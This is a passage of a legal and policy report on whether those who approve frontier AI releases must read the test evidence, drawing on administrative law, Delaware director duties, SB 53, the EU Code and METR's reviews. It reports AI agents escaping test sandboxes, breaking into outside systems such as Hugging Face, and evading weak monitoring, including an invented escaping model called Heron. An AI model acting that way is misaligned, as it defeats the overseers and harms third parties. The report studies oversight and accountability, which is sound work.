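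The court held that an official deciding whether to restore the visa "must read, identify, understand and evaluate" what the man had written. The official could then decide how much weight to give it. The effort required would depend on the length, clarity and relevance of the man's representations. The official could defer assessing the danger of persecution because the man could still apply for a protection visa, which exists to deal with that danger.

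The word "read" might seem to rule out relying on a summary. Joseph McQueen, an American citizen whose visa the government cancelled in 2019, invoked that wording in 2021. He had sent the minister letters from his partner, his children and himself, course certificates and a parole board's finding that he would not be an unacceptable risk to the community. With other papers, these came to 213 pages. The department added a 13-page submission and 15 pages of draft reasons. The minister read only the department's 28 pages and decided not to restore the visa.

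Two lower courts found for McQueen. They thought the minister had taken on a personal duty by choosing not to delegate the decision, and that a reader might form a different impression from McQueen's handwriting than from an official's typed account. McQueen's liberty was at stake, and he couldn't appeal to a tribunal as he could have if an official had made the decision.

The High Court of Australia unanimously reversed them. It held that the minister could rely on the summary alone, as long as it was "accurate and contains a full account of the essential content". Differences of tone, emphasis or handwriting weren't essential. Nobody had suggested that the department's 28 pages misdescribed or omitted any of McQueen's representations. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* calls the judgment "somewhat mundane" because the court largely restated old principles.

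The minister adopted draft reasons stating that he had considered the documents McQueen sent in. He no longer disputed that he hadn't read them, and five of the seven judges said the statement should not be accepted as accurate. The decision was still lawful. A signed statement that someone has considered the documents is therefore poor evidence that they opened them, and in Australia it can be wrong without invalidating the decision.

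The judges differed slightly on whether the minister must at least consider opening the attachments. The five said he must if the department asks him to look at a document himself. The other two thought that failing to consider it wouldn't invalidate the decision on its own, because what mattered was whether he had missed something important.

*McQueen* puts a heavy burden on the challenger, who has to find a significant difference between the summary and the full papers. McQueen had both because he had written much of the original material, but a challenger who never sees the briefing can't make that comparison.

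A summary, however good, is no help if the decision-maker never receives it. *When Ministerial Decisions Must Be Made Personally* (Isdale, 2023) discusses *Davis*, a High Court case from the year before *McQueen*, in which immigration officials had made decisions that a statute reserved for the minister. The minister had instructed them to reject requests that weren't exceptional enough to pass on. The court held that the officials had acted unlawfully by going beyond helping the minister.

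### Experts who don't know the subject

In all these cases, the courts assumed that whoever wrote the summary understood the material. The European Court of Justice dealt with the opposite problem in 1991. The Technical University of Munich had imported a Japanese electron microscope for research. It could avoid customs duty if no manufacturer in the European Community made an equivalent instrument. The European Commission consulted a group of experts from the member states and decided that an equivalent existed, so the university had to pay.

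The judges accepted that the question was technical and that the Commission needed freedom to judge it. But they thought this freedom made fair procedure even more important, since a court can't easily check the technical conclusion itself. The Commission therefore had to examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, let the university put its view, and give adequate reasons for its decision.

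The Commission had no other source of technical information and always followed the group's opinion, so the judges looked at the group's expertise. Nothing showed that its members knew enough about chemistry, biology and geographical sciences, the fields in which the university would use the microscope, or that they had asked anyone who did. The court held that the Commission had failed in its duty of careful examination. The Commission had also failed to let the university state its case or to explain the decision properly, and the decision was invalid.

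A Commission official could not have cured this defect by reading the group's full opinion. In the other cases, a court compares the summary with the evidence behind it, but here there was little competent analysis to summarise. The ruling suggests that a decision-maker who always follows an advisory committee should know who is on it and whether they are qualified to answer the particular question. It would be sensible to check this for any committee that covers biology, hacking and AI research at once.

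### What would these courts make of the Heron summary?

If approving Heron, the invented model from the start of this report, were a minister's decision under these rules, the executive's 48 minutes or 13 days would hardly matter, because either was long enough to read her one-page summary. A court would probably start with what the summary said. It correctly reported a score of 38 per cent against a threshold of 50, but it described six escapes to the internet as minor technical problems since resolved, which was not a fair description.

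The challenger would then need a statute that obliged the executive to consider whether the model could escape. With one, *Peko-Wallsend* would be a strong precedent, because the company's own appendix recorded the six failed runs and the executive's ignorance of them wouldn't protect the decision. The company could reply that Peko's letter had plainly stated the location of the deposit, whereas its appendix mentioned only connection errors, and nobody had recognised what they meant. The challenger could then use the Munich case to ask whether anyone who had reviewed the test was qualified to notice.

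If the statute made the executive responsible only for checking the score against the threshold, the summary would be good enough.

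## Does any such duty bind the people who approve AI releases?

Administrative law governs public bodies, so the cases on officials don't bind a company's release committee. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, doesn't owe the duty that the *Morgan* cases placed on the Secretary of Agriculture. A similar duty could still arise from company law, a developer's published promises, or a government approval that a court can review. So far, none of these clearly requires the person who signs off to read the test results. Company law comes closest, but it mainly addresses whether bad news reaches the directors.

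### Directors must inform themselves

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware directors must inform themselves before deciding. The best-known case is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, from 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran a railcar-leasing company called Trans Union, had negotiated its sale at $55 a share. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after he had spoken for 20 minutes. They had no valuation study and hadn't seen the merger agreement. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening without having read it either. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent.

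This looks like a duty to read, but it is fairly easy to meet. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, or on outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. Trans Union's directors lost that protection because Van Gorkom barely knew the terms he was describing, and the court said the statute covered "good faith, not blind, reliance". Like the European judges in the Munich microscope case, the court cared whether the adviser knew the subject. The directors would probably have won if a competent officer had given them an accurate summary and answered their questions.

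A year later, Delaware let companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. If a company has such a clause, a shareholder who proves only that the directors read too little will usually recover nothing from them.

Section 141(e) mentions directors and members of board committees, but not officers. Under OpenAI's Appendix B, the chief executive approves releases as an officer. Officers also owe a duty of care, and a charter can't protect them from claims brought on the company's behalf. In principle, this leaves the executive who signs off more exposed to liability than the board. A court might hold him liable for relying on a summary, but that is only an inference, and a court would probably let him rely on competent staff within reason.

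### Whether bad news reaches the board

Boards leave most product launches to management, so there may be no board decision for *Van Gorkom* to apply to. A separate duty, from the 1996 *Caremark* case, covers how directors oversee decisions they don't make themselves. According to JD Supra's *Why 'Mission-Critical' Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors*, directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system or consciously ignore red flags that the system is failing. Courts treat either failure as bad faith. A charter clause that excuses carelessness is therefore no defence, as Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains.

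*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Its managers had received positive listeria tests, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead, holding that directors must try in good faith to set up a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting.

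Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over the 737 MAX. According to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board received no regular safety reports, and it failed to act after a fatal crash in 2018. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed in 2021. As in *Marchand*, the court ruled only that the shareholders had alleged enough, not that the directors were liable.

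These courts wanted a reliable way for bad news to reach the board. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* notes that directors can decide how to design one, though occasional updates from management may not be enough for a critical risk. A director of an AI company could meet the duty without reading an evaluation report, as long as the board had a committee, a regular schedule and a process for escalating serious findings to it, and she followed up on what she heard. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the audit committee of an electric vehicle parts maker had received warnings about irregular transactions for years. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* notes that the court rejected the "trappings of oversight" as a defence.

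This duty would achieve very little in the case of Heron, the invented model that escaped its test environment. An engineer filed the escape as a configuration fault, so even an excellent reporting system would have had nothing to report to the directors, and no director could have consciously ignored the escape.

It is also uncertain whether the stricter version of the duty applies to AI safety. Delaware courts have been toughest on "mission-critical" risks but have given no clear test for which risks qualify, according to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. Stanford Law School thinks the safety of self-improving AI could plausibly qualify, but acknowledges that no court has said so. The main obstacle is the *SolarWinds* case. Hackers had used the company's software updates to enter its customers' networks, and shareholders sued,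 blaming the board for poor oversight of cybersecurity. The courts dismissed the suit because the shareholders hadn't alleged specific facts that showed bad faith. Delaware treats ordinary business risk more leniently than a breach of law. SB 53 may therefore matter in Delaware as well as California, because it makes part of AI safety a legal obligation that a board has to monitor.

In 2023 the *McDonald's* case extended the duty of oversight to officers. Within their own areas, they must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems and must report red flags to the board. At an AI company, the duty would cover the head of safety and probably the executive who approves releases.

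The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in show how hard such a claim would be to prove. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to an evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. If a senior officer recognised these events as signs of escape and kept quiet, shareholders might have a case. Misreading the signs would be a mistake rather than bad faith. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the board's safety committee.

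Accepting the same reassurances would be riskier now. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes the failure that matters as not reassessing one's reliance on a system when events call it into question. After July 2026, an OpenAI director who was told that the test environments were secure would have good reason to ask for the evidence.

Normally, only shareholders can bring these claims, on the company's behalf. Neither Hugging Face nor a member of the public could bring a *Caremark* claim against OpenAI's directors.

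### Does public-benefit status help?

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are also public-benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit in its charter. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if it is informed, disinterested and within the bounds of sound judgement. Section 141(e) still lets directors inform themselves through other people's reports.

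The public gains no right to sue either. Under the statute, the company's public benefit purpose does not create a duty to outsiders for its directors. Shareholders can enforce the balancing duty if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. After Anthropic's planned stock market listing, many investors could meet the $2 million threshold. They would have few other ways to discipline the board. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, reported the company's warning that shareholders might find it difficult to replace directors.

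OpenAI has accepted stricter terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. On safety and security, the operating company's directors may consider only its mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The terms do not change how much the directors have to read.

The memorandum also promises the Safety and Security Committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That goes further than Appendix B, under which a release doesn't have to wait for the committee, but it is unclear how much further because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that creates the right. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for information or more data before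 its "final review". His testimony is some of the best evidence that anyone above OpenAI's chief executive examines a model before its release, though he didn't say how closely the members read what they get.

The memorandum entitles Kolter to all the safety information that the operating company's board receives, but no clause requires him or his colleagues to read it. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that this committee of part-time directors has its own staff, who could read the longer documents for them.

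OpenAI's structure gives the public one legal advantage. The directors of the non-profit owe duties of care and loyalty to its public beneficiaries, and California's attorney general supervises charities there. He could presumably argue that a director who never looked at the evidence had breached the duty of care, a claim that no public official could bring at most companies. He would still have to overcome the directors' right to rely on others.

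### Breaking a published promise

SB 53's fine for breaking a published framework is the most direct penalty. The maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The Act's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements. But the penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), lists breaking the framework separately, so a company could probably be liable for an honest failure to follow its own procedure.

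It is harder to determine which document the penalties apply to. Not For Private Gain argues that they apply to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to Appendix B for deployment decisions, so the state could argue that Appendix B is part of OpenAI's commitment. OpenAI could reply that referring to the appendix doesn't commit the company to following it. Even if the state won, it would establish only that the advisory group must review the relevant materials and that its recommendations must inform the decision.

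Anthropic has promised more, in a policy that requires its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to carry out a "final review" of each Risk Report. If one of them approved a report without opening it, and a court treated the policy as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the state would have a reasonable case.

A watchdog has already accused OpenAI of violating the new law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied it. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something that "some have claimed".

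California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the law against conduct that harms a whole community. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

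California is seeking court orders, repayment of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

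The suit is about testing, but its argument about misleading statements could also apply to approvals. If a company told customers that its executives had examined the evidence for a model, and they hadn't, a state could call that deceptive. The statement "our safety committee reviewed the model" would be much harder to challenge, because the company could prove that the committee had met.

In a case filed in June, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct". According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that he overruled safety staff to launch GPT-4o before a Google product. Recklessness is easier to prove against someone who had read the warning, so an executive worried about lawsuits might prefer a short, reassuring summary.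 *Caremark* partly deals with this by making directors liable if they have no reporting system at all, but a director who has one and receives only good news from it is fairly safe.

### Could a court review the government's approval?

In the United States, people can generally challenge an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it is final and has legal consequences. A voluntary review, such as the one under the June 2026 executive order, probably doesn't qualify, because companies choose when and how to take part, as Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains.

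OpenAI seems to have been legally free to launch GPT-5.6 without the go-ahead that officials gave it in July. It could have argued that the government's request was in effect an unlawful order. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had argued in May that the administration lacked authority to mandate vetting. But OpenAI agreed to the request, and a company that hopes for a quick approval next time has little reason to sue.

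The directive against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, was binding. It cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Congress exempted decisions under that act from the ordinary judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could still have argued that the directive violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but it couldn't have brought the standard claim, available since *Overton Park*, that the official had failed to consider the relevant evidence. Its actual complaint was close to that claim. Anthropic objected that the decision lacked transparency and clear technical evidence, according to Paganini (2026) in *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models*.

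People at risk from a model would have an even weaker case if they thought the government had cleared it too quickly. To sue in federal court, they would need a concrete injury that had happened or was about to happen, and a fear of disaster that everybody shares is unlikely to be enough. Courts also presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

A statutory licence would change some of this. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that either CAISI or a licensed private verifier should decide whether a model is safe to release. If CAISI refused a licence, the developer could normally challenge the refusal in court, where a judge could check it against the record. A rival, or someone with a specific injury, might be able to challenge an approval. A duty to consider the evidence personally, like the one in *Morgan*, would probably arise only if Congress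 also required a formal hearing. If a private verifier made the decision, administrative law might not apply, so Congress would have to write any duty to consider the evidence into the statute.

In Europe, the AI Office receives a developer's Model Report but does not approve the model, so at that stage there is usually no decision to challenge. If the Commission fines a developer or orders it to restrict or withdraw a model, the developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The Munich ruling would then be directly relevant, because the Commission would have had to examine the case carefully and impartially. Anyone else who wanted to challenge the decision would have to show that it concerned them directly and individually, which is very difficult.

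### Should the principle carry over anyway?

The best argument for extending the duty to companies is that the public bears a risk it can't assess. Under *Morgan*, courts trust an official's findings because they assume he has considered the evidence, and the public trusts a developer's findings in much the same way. If it does so because it believes somebody responsible has weighed the evidence, it seems fair to require that somebody has. Hugging Face wasn't OpenAI's customer and never agreed to take part in its test. It would be odd if the law entitled Trans Union's shareholders to an informed decision about the price of their shares but gave no similar protection to people in Hugging Face's position.

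However, the duty in *Morgan* existed to protect a hearing. The market agencies had a right to present evidence and arguments, and that right was worthless if the person who decided ignored them. A release approval has no parties and no hearing, so an executive who skips the evidence isn't ignoring anyone's submission. A release approval also has a different purpose. The Secretary was supposed to judge fairly between the agencies and their customers, whereas a chief executive has a large stake in the launch, and reading the evidence wouldn't remove it. If the aim is a safe release, an independent expert with the power to refuse may do more to achieve that than an executive who has read the evidence.

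The second argument is right as a matter of law, because a court would have no basis for applying *Morgan* to a private company. It is a weaker reason for legislators to do nothing. The Australian minister's duty in *Peko-Wallsend* came from a statute that required him to consider particular matters, not from a hearing. A legislature could impose that kind of duty on a developer without creating parties or a hearing, but it would have to specify what the person approving the release must consider.

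## How is a release decision recorded, and who can test the record?

The leading developers write down much of the evidence for a release and publish some of it, but none of their frameworks commits them to recording what the approver read. OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's reasoning, and Anthropic's executives have to send their decision on each Risk Report to the board. European and Californian rules require developers to keep certain documents for years, but most of these are about the model. Outsiders can test these records only if a company, a regulator or a court lets them. When METR tested one of Anthropic's records in October 2026, it agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

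### What a complete record would hold

Someone who wanted to check a release decision a year later would need at least these things:

1. The exact version of the model, including its standing instructions and safeguards.
2. The evidence that staff supplied, with the date and time they sent each document.
3. Who read which documents, and who read only a summary.
4. Any dissent, in the dissenter's own words.
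5. The conditions of the approval, such as a limit on who gets access.
6. The reason for accepting the residual risk.
7. The name of the person who decided.

The version matters because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as GPT-4o users discovered in April 2025. Dates matter because documents can change too. OpenAI expanded its account of one Astra test's limitations six days after the release, and only a dated copy could show whether the approver had the fuller account.

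The third item would be easy to collect, since most document systems already log who opens a file. Such a log can prove that nobody opened the document, though not that anybody read page 60. The Australian judges who set aside two visa cancellations relied on similar evidence.

For Heron, the invented model, a complete record would show that the executive had opened the one-page summary but not the appendix. It wouldn't list the six escapes, because nobody had recognised them, but it would preserve the appendix and the transcripts, so anyone who later wondered about the connection errors could find out what had happened.

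### What developers promise to write down

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI documents the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, and the group's decision and reasoning. Staff can ask for a summary. OpenAI says its leadership "can approve or reject" the group's recommendations, but the framework doesn't commit the company to recording leadership's reasons, even when leadership overrules the group. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework partly fills this gap by committing the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, though not who accepted them.

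Anthropic's policy should produce a better file. Its executives send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the full report and the internal feedback along with their decision, so the evidence, objections and outcome are in one place. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Risk Report is also supposed to review past decisions. He warns that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, and the company had gone from version 3.0 to version 3.4 by July. Anthropic doesn't have to produce a file like this for a release between two Risk Reports.

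At Google DeepMind, the core of any record would be the residual risk assessment and, for a model at a critical level, the safety case. The company surely keeps minutes, but its framework doesn't describe them, and an outsider wouldn't know which committee to ask for them.

### What the published documents leave out

OpenAI's posts on the September release of Astra give a reason for accepting the risk but don't name an approver. They also don't mention the advisory group, so a reader can't tell whether the group recommended the release or whether any member disagreed. David Robinson, who resigned about a month after the launch, was the lead writer of Astra's system card, according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, but writing the card is not the same as approving the model.

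Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on 14 August, with a section on the limitations of its misalignment assessment. The policy specifies the offices of the two executives who must approve the report, so a reader can work out who they were. But approving the report is different from approving a launch, because it covers several models over about five months, including one called Model 2 that Anthropic has no plans to release. Under the policy's procedure, colleagues' objections go to the board and the Trust, not to the public.

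An older document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), went further. It names four authors and the two colleagues who reviewed their work, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Anthropic published the internal review with the report, along with a review by METR. This was a practice run on models already in use, so no release depended on it. Still, it suggests that security and commercial secrecy don't prevent a company from naming the people responsible or publishing what their colleagues thought.

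These documents don't show which papers an approver received before a given launch, when the papers arrived, or how many the approver opened.

### What the law makes companies keep

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Five years for information that a developer redacts from documents it must publish | Ten years after release for documentation of the model and its evaluations; five years for incident records |
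| Unredacted copies | The developer keeps the redacted information | The AI Office receives the Model Report, with only the redactions that national security law requires |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | First report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for staff who work on the most serious risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | No retaliation; a yearly reminder to staff of the company's policy |

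SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it must publish, along with anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the attorney general can ask for it later. The Act doesn't require developers to publish minutes of approval meetings, so a developer that took no minutes would not break these rules.

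The EU Code comes closer, because signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code. A decision to accept a model's risks is clearly one of these. But a signatory could record that decision in full without noting whether the executive had read the evidence or only a summary.

The two sets of rules differ most on incidents. California's definition of an incident mostly requires death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, since nobody was hurt and the models were trying to pass a test. Under the Code, developers must report a serious cyberattack by a model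 within five days. Ziosi's list of things California still has to improve includes getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

Neither set of rules would produce a report on Heron, because staff can't report an incident they have filed as a connection error.

A tester with doubts about Heron could go to the attorney general, though. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. Large developers must update their directors and officers at least every quarter on reports made through the anonymous channel.

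Whether breaking a safety policy also breaches the Act depends on which document counts as the company's legal framework. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for this purpose. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this framework contains nothing binding about internal deployments, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needs the flexibility. An employee who revealed that an executive had approved a Risk Report without reading it might therefore be exposing a breach of company policy but not of the law.

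### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had tested Anthropic's reports before. For METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages missing from the public version. It also shared a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the report generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the February Risk Report. It didn't think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

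METR's October review covered the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic had just raised from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the full internal version of the August report and didn't examine the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes to the wording and improved part of its methodology, but kept its conclusions.

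METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But Jurkovic and colleagues believed this mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

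A reviewer can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it. An inspector might judge a footbridge safe because only a few people cross at a time, but find that the engineer's calculations don't prove it could carry a crowd. The bridge can stay open, but nobody should rely on the calculations when the crowd arrives. METR's reason for calling the risk low will likewise weaken as models become more capable, and Anthropic has released a new model since. An approver who read only the word "low" wouldn't know that the rating would soon be out of date.

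The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the public report could have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of what the monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them, possibly including a model.

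In November METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research with much better access, including extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. This time Anthropic redacted a good deal from what METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risks.

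That summer, OpenAI set tighter terms for a pilot review of its monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices. They wrote a 61-page report for the company, and the public got a broad summary.

| Review | What the reviewers could use | The company's control over publication | What readers can learn about redactions |
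|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Veto and redaction | Anthropic made none |
| METR, Anthropic, November 2026 | A private version of the report, internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether important findings depended on them |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | Summary only, with redaction of sensitive information | The reviewers could not disclose them independently |

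The third column matters less if readers can tell that something is missing. METR had that right in November. Both evaluators expect OpenAI to be more open in future.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The stated aim is to let evaluators see what the company can't safely show everyone. Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't do this job. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

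The last point is the hardest to answer, because METR can't demand a document or delay a launch. The published reviews give less reason to worry about bias, since METR told Anthropic twice in six months that a report didn't adequately support its conclusion. But when a company can veto publication, as Anthropic could in October, readers see only the reviews it has allowed.

### The incident that the first search missed

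Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Staff had found them with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, they found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. They found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

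The circumstances were much like Heron's. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. According to thezvi, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but Calvin criticised this wording and the company later walked it back. The misconfiguration gave Claude access to those systems but doesn't explain why it broke into them.

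METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in March, five months before anyone knew about the January incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic's executives could have discovered the incident by reading the report more closely. Staff could find it in August because they had kept the transcripts. The Code's ten-year rule covers descriptions of evaluations and their results, which may not include every transcript, so a company could follow the rule and still delete the transcript that showed an incident.

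Records of safeguards can also be wrong. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 they weren't running on conversations with contractors. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Executives who approved models during that period presumably believed that the filters covered everybody. To find out otherwise, they would have needed someone to check whether the filters were on.

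### Internal auditors

Checking such things is ordinary work for internal auditors, who are standard in banks, listed companies and public bodies. They work for the company but report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that they examine AI developers at three levels:

- The model: whether dangerous-capability tests measure real behaviour, and whether safeguards hold up under attack.
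- The systems around it: access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response.
- Governance: board oversight, safety committees, release gates, and the power to override them.

An auditor working at the second level might have caught the missing filters. The third level covers release approval, and Gomez and colleagues rate it the cheapest and least disruptive of the three. Its findings also stay valid longest, because companies change their approval processes less often than people invent new jailbreaks. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance of AI developers covered governance or whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

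To check a release approval, an auditor would need more than the organisation chart and the written policy. Gomez and colleagues list four kinds of information an auditor might see: structural, procedural, operational and technical. With operational information, which includes staff interviews and incident records, an auditor could compare what the testers knew with what the approver received. Technical access to logs and code would let the auditor check the testers too, but it creates a greater risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues therefore consider giving auditors different levels of access, limiting how long access lasts, or having auditors work in a secure room.

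An internal auditor could also examine the successful launches, which outsiders rarely hear much about. By the paper's figures, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit at one developer would cover about three. Three launches are too few to prove much, but a board could learn whether its chief executive usually opens the full reports.

An internal auditor is an employee, and so may hesitate to tell the board that a powerful founder didn't read the appendices. An outside firm would be more independent, but hiring one would let more people outside the company see its secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists.

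### Could detailed minutes do harm?

A cautious lawyer would object that opponents can quote a detailed record against the company. If the head of testing writes that a model isn't ready and the company launches it anyway, plaintiffs will probably lead with that sentence in any lawsuit. Staff who expect this may soften their objections or make them by phone, which could leave the company with longer but less honest minutes.

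That is a real danger with word-for-word minutes, but thin minutes carry risks too. In *Marchand*, the case about contaminated ice cream, a shareholder obtained the board's minutes, and the claim survived partly because they showed no regular discussion of food safety. In a serious lawsuit, the other side will usually also get emails and chat messages, which tend to be franker than minutes and easier to take out of context. A record can sometimes protect people. A dated note from OpenAI's lawyers could have helped settle whether they had said that a model didn't need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. Instead, the court heard about it from Mira Murati some two and a half years later.

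Only the dissents and the reasons in a complete record require people to be frank. Most of the record is routine facts, such as the model's version, the list of documents, the times and the approver's name. American law gives government agencies some protection for frank advice, because they can often keep advice given before a decision confidential while disclosing the facts. Companies have no equivalent, except for what they tell their lawyers to get legal advice.

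OpenAI apparently thinks written objections are worth the risk, at least for training, since it included them in its safety-case guidelines three months after Florida sued the company.

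## What would a duty to read the evidence look like, and would it help?

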